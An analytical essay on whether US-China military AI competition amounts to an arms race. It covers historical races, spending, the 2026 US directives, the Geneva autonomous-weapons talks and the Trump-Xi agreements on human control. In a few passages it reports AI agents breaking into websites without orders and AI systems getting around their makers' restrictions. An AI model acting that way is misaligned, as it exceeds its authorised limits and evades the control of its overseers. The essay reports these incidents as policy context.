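Firmness worked for Britain in its naval race with Germany before the First World War. Britain had correctly judged that Germany wanted to challenge it at sea, and the extra ships it ordered after overestimating German shipbuilding were useful in the war. But winning the race did not prevent the war, and the rivalry had pushed Britain closer to France and Russia, which made Germany feel surrounded. Britain's advantage was that it cared more about its navy and could keep paying for it, while Germany also had to fund a large army.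 The United States can't count on China having to spend its money elsewhere.

### Scharre's objection to the term

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes on autonomous weapons, denies that there is any AI arms race comparable to these. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he notes that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. He also applies a test that the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. In an arms race, two comparable rivals both increase military spending abnormally fast, in response to each other rather than for domestic reasons. Military spending normally grows 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows more than 10%, sometimes 20 to 25%. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget, which is far too little to have much effect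 on total military spending.

That figure is old, and whether the two countries pass Wallace's threshold now depends on which spending is counted. The Pentagon's budget request for AI grew by about 31% a year between 2021 and 2024, before inflation. The PLA published 20% more AI contract awards in the last eight months of 2024 than in the same months of 2023. Wallace's threshold was for total military spending. Both countries might pass it if it applied to AI alone, but spending on almost any new technology grows fast at first. The figures also don't show that either country is spending more because of the other, which is the part of the definition that matters for the China argument.

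Not all of the earlier cases pass the test either. Germany was not racing to build an atomic bomb, and the United States had already given up biological weapons when the Soviet Union expanded its programme. The naval race fits best of the four, and Scharre calls it a classic example. He also cites the nuclear competition of the Cold War, which included the missile gap.

Scharre still sees dangers in military AI, but he thinks "security dilemma" describes the situation better than "arms race". He gives an example from the First World War, when Germany's interest in poison gas arose partly from fear of French work on it. Gas made the war crueller without giving either side much of an advantage. He also worries that talk of a race will lead militaries to skip tests. The Pentagon ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect on the V-22 Osprey aircraft, and that effect later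 caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so a military can skip tests even without a rival, and fear of one would add to the pressure.

### How AI differs from the earlier weapons

| Weapon | Secrecy | What outsiders could check | Who developed it | Civilian use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Nearly total | Little before Germany's defeat | Government, with contractors | Little at the time |
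| ICBMs | Sites hidden, strength exaggerated | Launch sites, once satellites could photograph them | Government, with contractors | Space launches |
| Biological weapons | Hidden in seemingly civilian institutes | Very little without defectors | Government | Vaccines and medicines |
| Battleships | Low; published laws and budgets | Ships in the yard and at sea | Government, with private shipyards | None |
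| Military AI | Models often public, military use often secret | Quality of released models, but hardly their use | Mostly private companies | Most of the market |

*AI and Arms Races*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, notes that people could tell who was ahead in earlier races by counting battleships, missiles or bombs. Satellite photographs ended fears of a missile gap because ICBMs needed large launch sites, but satellites can't photograph a drone's software. Missy Cummings, an AI expert cited by Belfield and Ruhl, warns that a country can fake progress in AI fairly easily, and that rivals may then spend heavily to match something that doesn't exist. Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet missile progress in much the same way, though he had to show a working rocket.

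In other ways AI is easier to observe than the bomb was. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that AI development does not yet have the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. An American researcher can download a Chinese model and test it the same day, whereas Compton could only guess what German physicists knew. Researchers can therefore check claims that China has nearly caught up in commercial models, but claims about what the PLA does with those models are harder to check, much like the estimates of 1960.

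AI most resembles biology in its mix of civilian and military work. A laboratory that makes vaccines can hide one that makes weapons. This mix makes cheating easier and restraint hard to demonstrate. The United States could destroy its germ stocks, but it could not show China that it had removed AI from its forces.

The role of private companies is newer. Contractors built the plants for the Manhattan Project, but they did not own the bomb's design or sell it to the public, so they could not set terms for its use. Scientists could refuse to take part, but when Rotblat did, the government still had everything it needed. An AI company owns its product and can withhold it. Its refusal may matter more than Rotblat's did because the government can't easily replace that product.

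Rivals have sometimes shared safety measures while competing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing it did not require America to give up any missiles, and it made an accidental attack on America less likely. Methods for keeping an AI weapon under its commander's control might be worth sharing for the same reason.

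### What a fair sample would include

Either side can support its position by choosing which cases to cite. Critics of the China argument cite the German bomb and the missile gap, while its supporters can cite Biopreparat and the Kaiser's fleet. Belfield and Ruhl chose two mistaken sprints as warnings, and they say that not every sprint is a mistake. Four cases selected this way can't establish how often fear of a rival is mistaken.

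The evidence also includes cases where governments underestimated a rival. The historian Houghton describes the shock of American intelligence officials in September 1949, when they discovered that the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb. The CIA had thought 1953 the most likely date. Not long before, US officials had overestimated Germany's programme.

Cases in which a government ignored a false alarm are the hardest to find, because nothing happened afterwards. In December 1958 the magazine *Aviation Week* reported that the Soviets were flying a nuclear-powered bomber. President Eisenhower refused to start a crash programme, and Kennedy cancelled the American nuclear aircraft project in 1961. The Soviet aircraft was an ordinary bomber, and few people remember the episode.

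| | The rival's programme was large | The rival's programme was small or absent |
|---|---|---|
| The government armed | Anglo-German naval race | Atomic bomb; missile gap |
| The government held back | Biological weapons | Nuclear-powered bomber |

To fill all four boxes fairly, researchers would have to choose cases by a rule they fixed before they knew the outcomes. They might take every weapon that either superpower considered between 1945 and 1991, and record what each government believed about the other, what it did, and what archives later revealed. They could then calculate how often an alarm was false and how often a real programme went unnoticed. They would also have to record how serious each mistake was, since a hundred unnecessary missiles and one undetected smallpox weapon are not equally bad. Even then, software might differ too much from missiles for the old rates to apply.

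## How governments and companies have acted since the reversals

In an AI arms race, the United States and China would each spend more on military AI, drop limits on its use and cite the other's steps as the reason, and talks between them would fail. Some of this has happened since the companies began to change their rules in 2024, mostly on the American side. But in autumn 2026 the two governments agreed to talk about the risks of AI, and the US treasury secretary said both presidents wanted humans involved in military decisions.

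The strongest evidence of an arms race would be one government acting because of what the other did. Drone purchases and failed talks are weaker evidence, because two countries may both buy more drones when the price falls, and a third country may block the talks.

### Spending

The Pentagon's budget request for AI more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, to $1.8 billion. The companies' reversals can't have caused this growth, because the Pentagon drew up its 2024 request before any of them had loosened its rules. For 2026 it requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, which it listed as a separate category for the first time. Most of that money is for drones and other uncrewed vehicles, so the two figures aren't comparable. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth also announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed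 AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

China does not publish a figure for military AI spending, but it raised its published defence budget by 7.2% in each year from 2023 to 2025. Outside analysts think it spends more than it admits. The budget grew faster than the 4 to 5% a year that Scharre considers normal, but slower than the 10% he associates with an arms race, and its growth did not speed up after OpenAI, Meta and Google changed their rules. The PLA's public contract awards for AI grew by a fifth between 2023 and 2024, but most of that growth came before Meta and Google made their changes.

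These figures can't rule out a Chinese response. Armies take years to plan, fund and order equipment, so a reaction to Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026 might not appear in Chinese purchases until 2027 or later. AI spending could also have risen sharply while total spending held steady.

### Chinese responses to American steps

The United States and China have clashed most clearly over chips. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures within days. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* notes that China could restore its controls on rare earths, and that its suspension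 of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month.

American officials recognise that their controls affect what China does. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it may buy, because it was trying to build its own. Trump made the same point about a complete ban, saying that if America doesn't sell chips to the Chinese, "they'll make them themselves" (WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). Each government is responding to the other, and both say so. But they are quarrelling over who may buy and make the technology, and that would continue even if every American company restored its ban on military use.

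There is no comparable evidence about use restrictions. The best proof of a spiral would be a Chinese order or budget that cited the "any lawful use" clause, or the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, as a reason to build more or to allow machines more freedom. No such document is known, but this is only weak evidence against a spiral, since the PLA would probably keep it secret. China also wants to look like the more responsible power on AI, so it has a reason not to announce that it is copying the Pentagon. And Chinese planners may have had little to respond to if they never saw the companies' bans as American restraint.

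### The American directives of June 2026

Limits on military AI have fallen in the United States. Four companies loosened their rules, Hegseth ordered contracts without company limits, and in July 2026 OpenAI opened the way to offensive operations. At least one Chinese company, DeepSeek, also dropped a ban. Its model licence of October 2023 ruled out "military use in any way", but it later moved to the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence with no such ban. The licence for ChatGLM-6B, another Chinese model, also barred military purposes. These bans probably restrained the PLA very little, so the freedom the PLA gives its machines matters more in China. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says the PLA wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its enemies do (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). That aim would give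 the PLA a reason to cut the time humans spend checking a machine's advice, whatever American companies permit.

In June 2026 the White House seemed to change direction. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026), an article for Arms Control Today, contrasts two directives from that month with the administration's earlier policy. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had written that America was "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and should dismantle unnecessary regulations. In an executive order of 2 June, Trump told the National Security Agency to decide which models are advanced enough to need special attention. Developers may then choose to submit those models for government review before release. He also ordered a clearinghouse through which the government and companies would find and repair weaknesses in software.

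The second directive, a national security memorandum of 6 June, covers the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It directs them to adopt AI faster, but also to test that it is secure and works reliably. In January Hegseth had told commanders that moving too slowly was riskier than using imperfectly aligned models, so the demand for "rigorous" testing is a change of emphasis. Its practical effect will depend on officials, who must also remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and may count some tests among those barriers.

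The memorandum is much less cautious about what the government may do with AI. It bans "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" against US citizens, which adds little to existing law, and Amodei had complained that the law permits too much. The government may also end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly violate its policy. Klare thinks this power is meant to stop other companies from imposing limits as Anthropic had. Trump became more careful about faulty models but kept Hegseth's position that companies should not restrict lawful use.

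Klare attributes the change partly to AI systems that got around their makers' restrictions and partly to the dispute with Anthropic. He also points to Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding weaknesses in software. Experts soon realised that other companies, including Chinese ones, had similar models or were close to having them. Michael Sulmeyer, a former assistant secretary of defense, warned that China might be closer to its own Mythos than many American policymakers hoped.

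Fear of China therefore supported a cautious policy in this case. Unlike a system that chooses targets faster, repairing software protects Americans without threatening anyone in China. People who agree about the danger from China can still disagree about which to pay for first.

Congress has not passed a law that settles the matter. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgment and accountability as the military adopts AI, but neither had passed by late November.

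### Talks on military AI and autonomous weapons

In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The NSCAI had proposed seeking such a pledge in 2021, so China was accepting a limit that American hawks had wanted. Meta opened its models to the Pentagon that same month.

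The broader talks have gone worse. Three international summits on responsible military AI produced non-binding declarations, and support from the United States and China declined.

| Occasion | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Summit in The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed the declaration | Endorsed the declaration |
| Summit in Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed the declaration | Did not |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Human control of nuclear weapons | The same |
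| Summit in A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse the declaration | Did not |
| Conventional weapons talks, November 2026 | Against a mandate for a binding treaty | Supported or was open to a new protocol |

China withdrew its support first, when Biden was still president and only OpenAI and Anthropic had loosened their rules. A change in OpenAI's usage policy is unlikely to explain China's decision. The American position hardened later. The United States voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 and against one in 2025.

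The negotiations with the best chance of producing a treaty take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement that limits weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. On 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons and could serve as the basis for treaty talks (Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026)). The lack of a definition had been one of the NSCAI's reasons for opposing a ban.

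But the Americans had also weakened the proposed rules. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений*, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours in Geneva amending a draft and removed a requirement that a human check targets chosen by AI before a strike.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that the parties gave experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026, and in October 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" because a binding treaty is still possible. Campaigners were less impressed, and in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*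 (Los Angeles Times, 2026), Beatrice Fihn of Lex International describes the decision as "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

Russia did most to prevent a stronger result. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays a report by The Guardian, says diplomats accused the Russians of deliberately wasting time but credited the Americans with seeking a compromise. The United States still didn't want a binding treaty, and neither did Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea or Turkey. China was among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one.

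China gives up little by taking this stance, however. The convention's rules require every party to agree, so as long as Russia objects, other governments can favour a treaty without any risk of having to obey it. China has also defined autonomous weapons so narrowly that a ban on its terms would cover almost nothing. Its behaviour in Geneva doesn't prove that it would accept serious limits, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that China was the obstacle to them. The Americans could have tested China's sincerity by backing a binding mandate, but they chose not to do so.

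### The US-China meetings of September and November

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two governments had held an AI dialogue by 24 September, while Trump was still rejecting guardrails in public.

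In Washington the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* explains why such a channel might be useful. OpenAI's agents had broken into websites, including an Australian government data portal, without being ordered to. If American agents broke into a Chinese power company's network, Beijing might think it was under attack, and Washington would need a quick way to explain that it wasn't. Whether the channel works will depend on details such as who answers at each end and what counts as an incident, since a stolen model is a very different matter from a runaway agent.

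A hotline addresses the danger that one side mistakes an accident for an attack, a part of the security dilemma that has nothing to do with how many weapons each side has. It doesn't limit what either side builds, so governments can want one even if they don't intend to slow down.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and took opposite positions in public. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to be kept under human control (Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026)). Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he conceded that the technology has "some bad elements". According to the state news agency Xinhua, Xi told him that the two countries should work together to "prevent security risks associated with AI" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

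The next day Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Trump announced "joint guardrails" the same day but gave no details. His announcement doesn't necessarily contradict what he had said in Shenzhen, because a deal between two governments isn't global regulation.

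If Bessent is right, the agreement goes well beyond the 2024 nuclear pledge, but there are good reasons to doubt his account. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry wrote about keeping AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or who would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

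The wording Bessent used would also let both armies continue much as before. A commander who approves a campaign has been involved in it, even if drones then choose every target. A single strike may not count as "major". Both militaries already say that humans remain in command, and OpenAI's July principles, which don't require approval of each action, would probably satisfy a rule worded this way.

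Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", because the United States could keep humans in charge and still stay ahead in AI. He is right about research, since requiring an officer to approve a strike doesn't slow the development of the next model, but it may slow the strike itself. If each army thinks the other will react faster by leaving humans out, the agreement limits the speed they are competing for, and both will be tempted to break it unless they can check on each other.

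That same week, the American delegates in Geneva mentioned the Shenzhen discussions of human control but still declined to support a binding treaty. The United States may prefer a promise between two presidents because it is easier to get and easier to abandon. Still, the promise is evidence that the American government is not certain China would ignore any limit, since it would then have little reason to seek one.

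### Calls to slow down, and China on both sides of the argument

In 2026 people inside the AI industry also began to argue for slower development. An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" came out in July, and Amodei published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He asked for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and for governments to cooperate globally. Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would admit such evaluators too.

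In 2023 Amodei had told Congress that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries. The two positions are compatible if the danger lies in pausing alone, which was also the reason Anthropic gave in February when it dropped its pledge to pause. Coordination would meet this objection only if it included the competitors people are worried about, and an agreement among American companies would leave out Chinese ones.

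In January 2025 Alexandr Wang told Trump in a newspaper advertisement that America had to win the AI war. But on 22 November 2026, when he was Meta's chief AI officer, he wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of AI a thousand times smarter than people, and that researchers would have to depart from the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. None of these proposals would restore a ban on military use.

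Trump has refused to slow down, partly because of China. He had long argued that regulation would help China take the lead, and after Shenzhen he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (he prefers the term "super intelligence"). He also said he would accept "reasonable" rules, as long as they didn't destroy "trillions of dollars of value". That financial concern would apply even without a Chinese rival.

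Bessent gives a defensive version of the argument, saying that American companies have to stay at the frontier to protect the country from AI attacks by Chinese models. That is a good reason to keep developing the best defensive tools. But he is wrong to blame Chinese models for "any" AI attack that America sees, since OpenAI has admitted that its own agents broke into websites. Faster development at American companies may therefore bring more such break-ins as well as better defences.

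The same rivalry is also a reason to talk to China. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump's confidence that America is ahead gives him "more leeway" to approve discussions about AI. If the lead is as large as Trump says, the United States could do some extra testing without losing it, and one company's refusal to help with autonomous weapons would hardly endanger it. If the lead is small, slowing down without China is riskier, and a deal that binds both countries becomes more valuable.

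The rivalry with China is an argument for speed only if the American lead is too small to give up any of it and China would refuse or break a deal. Trump denies the first condition when he says the United States is ahead "by a lot", and his talks with Xi make sense only if he has some doubt about the second. Chan himself expects little from the talks and considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

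### Other causes

Much of what has happened since 2024 would probably have happened without competition between the United States and China. War is the most obvious other cause. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war, and Antena 3 reports that the United States and Israel used AI targeting systems for tens of thousands of strikes in Iran and Gaza. They wanted to find and hit more targets quickly, and China was not the enemy in either war.

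In Ukraine, drone operators increasingly give tasks to a group of aircraft instead of flying each one, according to RBC-Ukraine. Manufacturers there expect reconnaissance drones to fly without operators, though a human would still decide whether to strike. Ukraine is doing this because of Russia, but other armies can watch both wars and conclude that they need similar weapons. If the PLA does so, China and the United States may build the same weapons at the same time because both learned from the same battles.

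Britain, France, Germany and Turkey also opposed a binding treaty in Geneva, which supports this explanation. The first three have more reason to worry about Russia than about China, and Turkey isn't competing for the lead in AI. All four develop AI weapons, as the United States does, and evidently want to avoid binding limits on them. Competition with China therefore isn't needed to explain the American position on the treaty.

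Falling costs also encourage military use of AI. Chinese developers give away capable models that any army can run on its own computers, so armies can experiment with AI without a national AI programme. Competition among American companies for the Pentagon's business contributes too, and would do so even if their executives gave no thought to China's military.

Even the chip dispute, in which each side openly responds to the other, has domestic causes. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, attributes the November restrictions to divisions within Trump's administration. Such divisions can lead to restrictions without any new step by the Chinese government.

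The signs of cooperation also need scrutiny. Trump announced joint guardrails when he was under pressure over technology outages that had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Xi wanted to prevent further chip controls, so he had a reason to be agreeable about safety, and a general promise would commit him to little. The hotline is a better sign than the promises made in Shenzhen, because both governments announced it in writing and it will be easy to check whether it exists.
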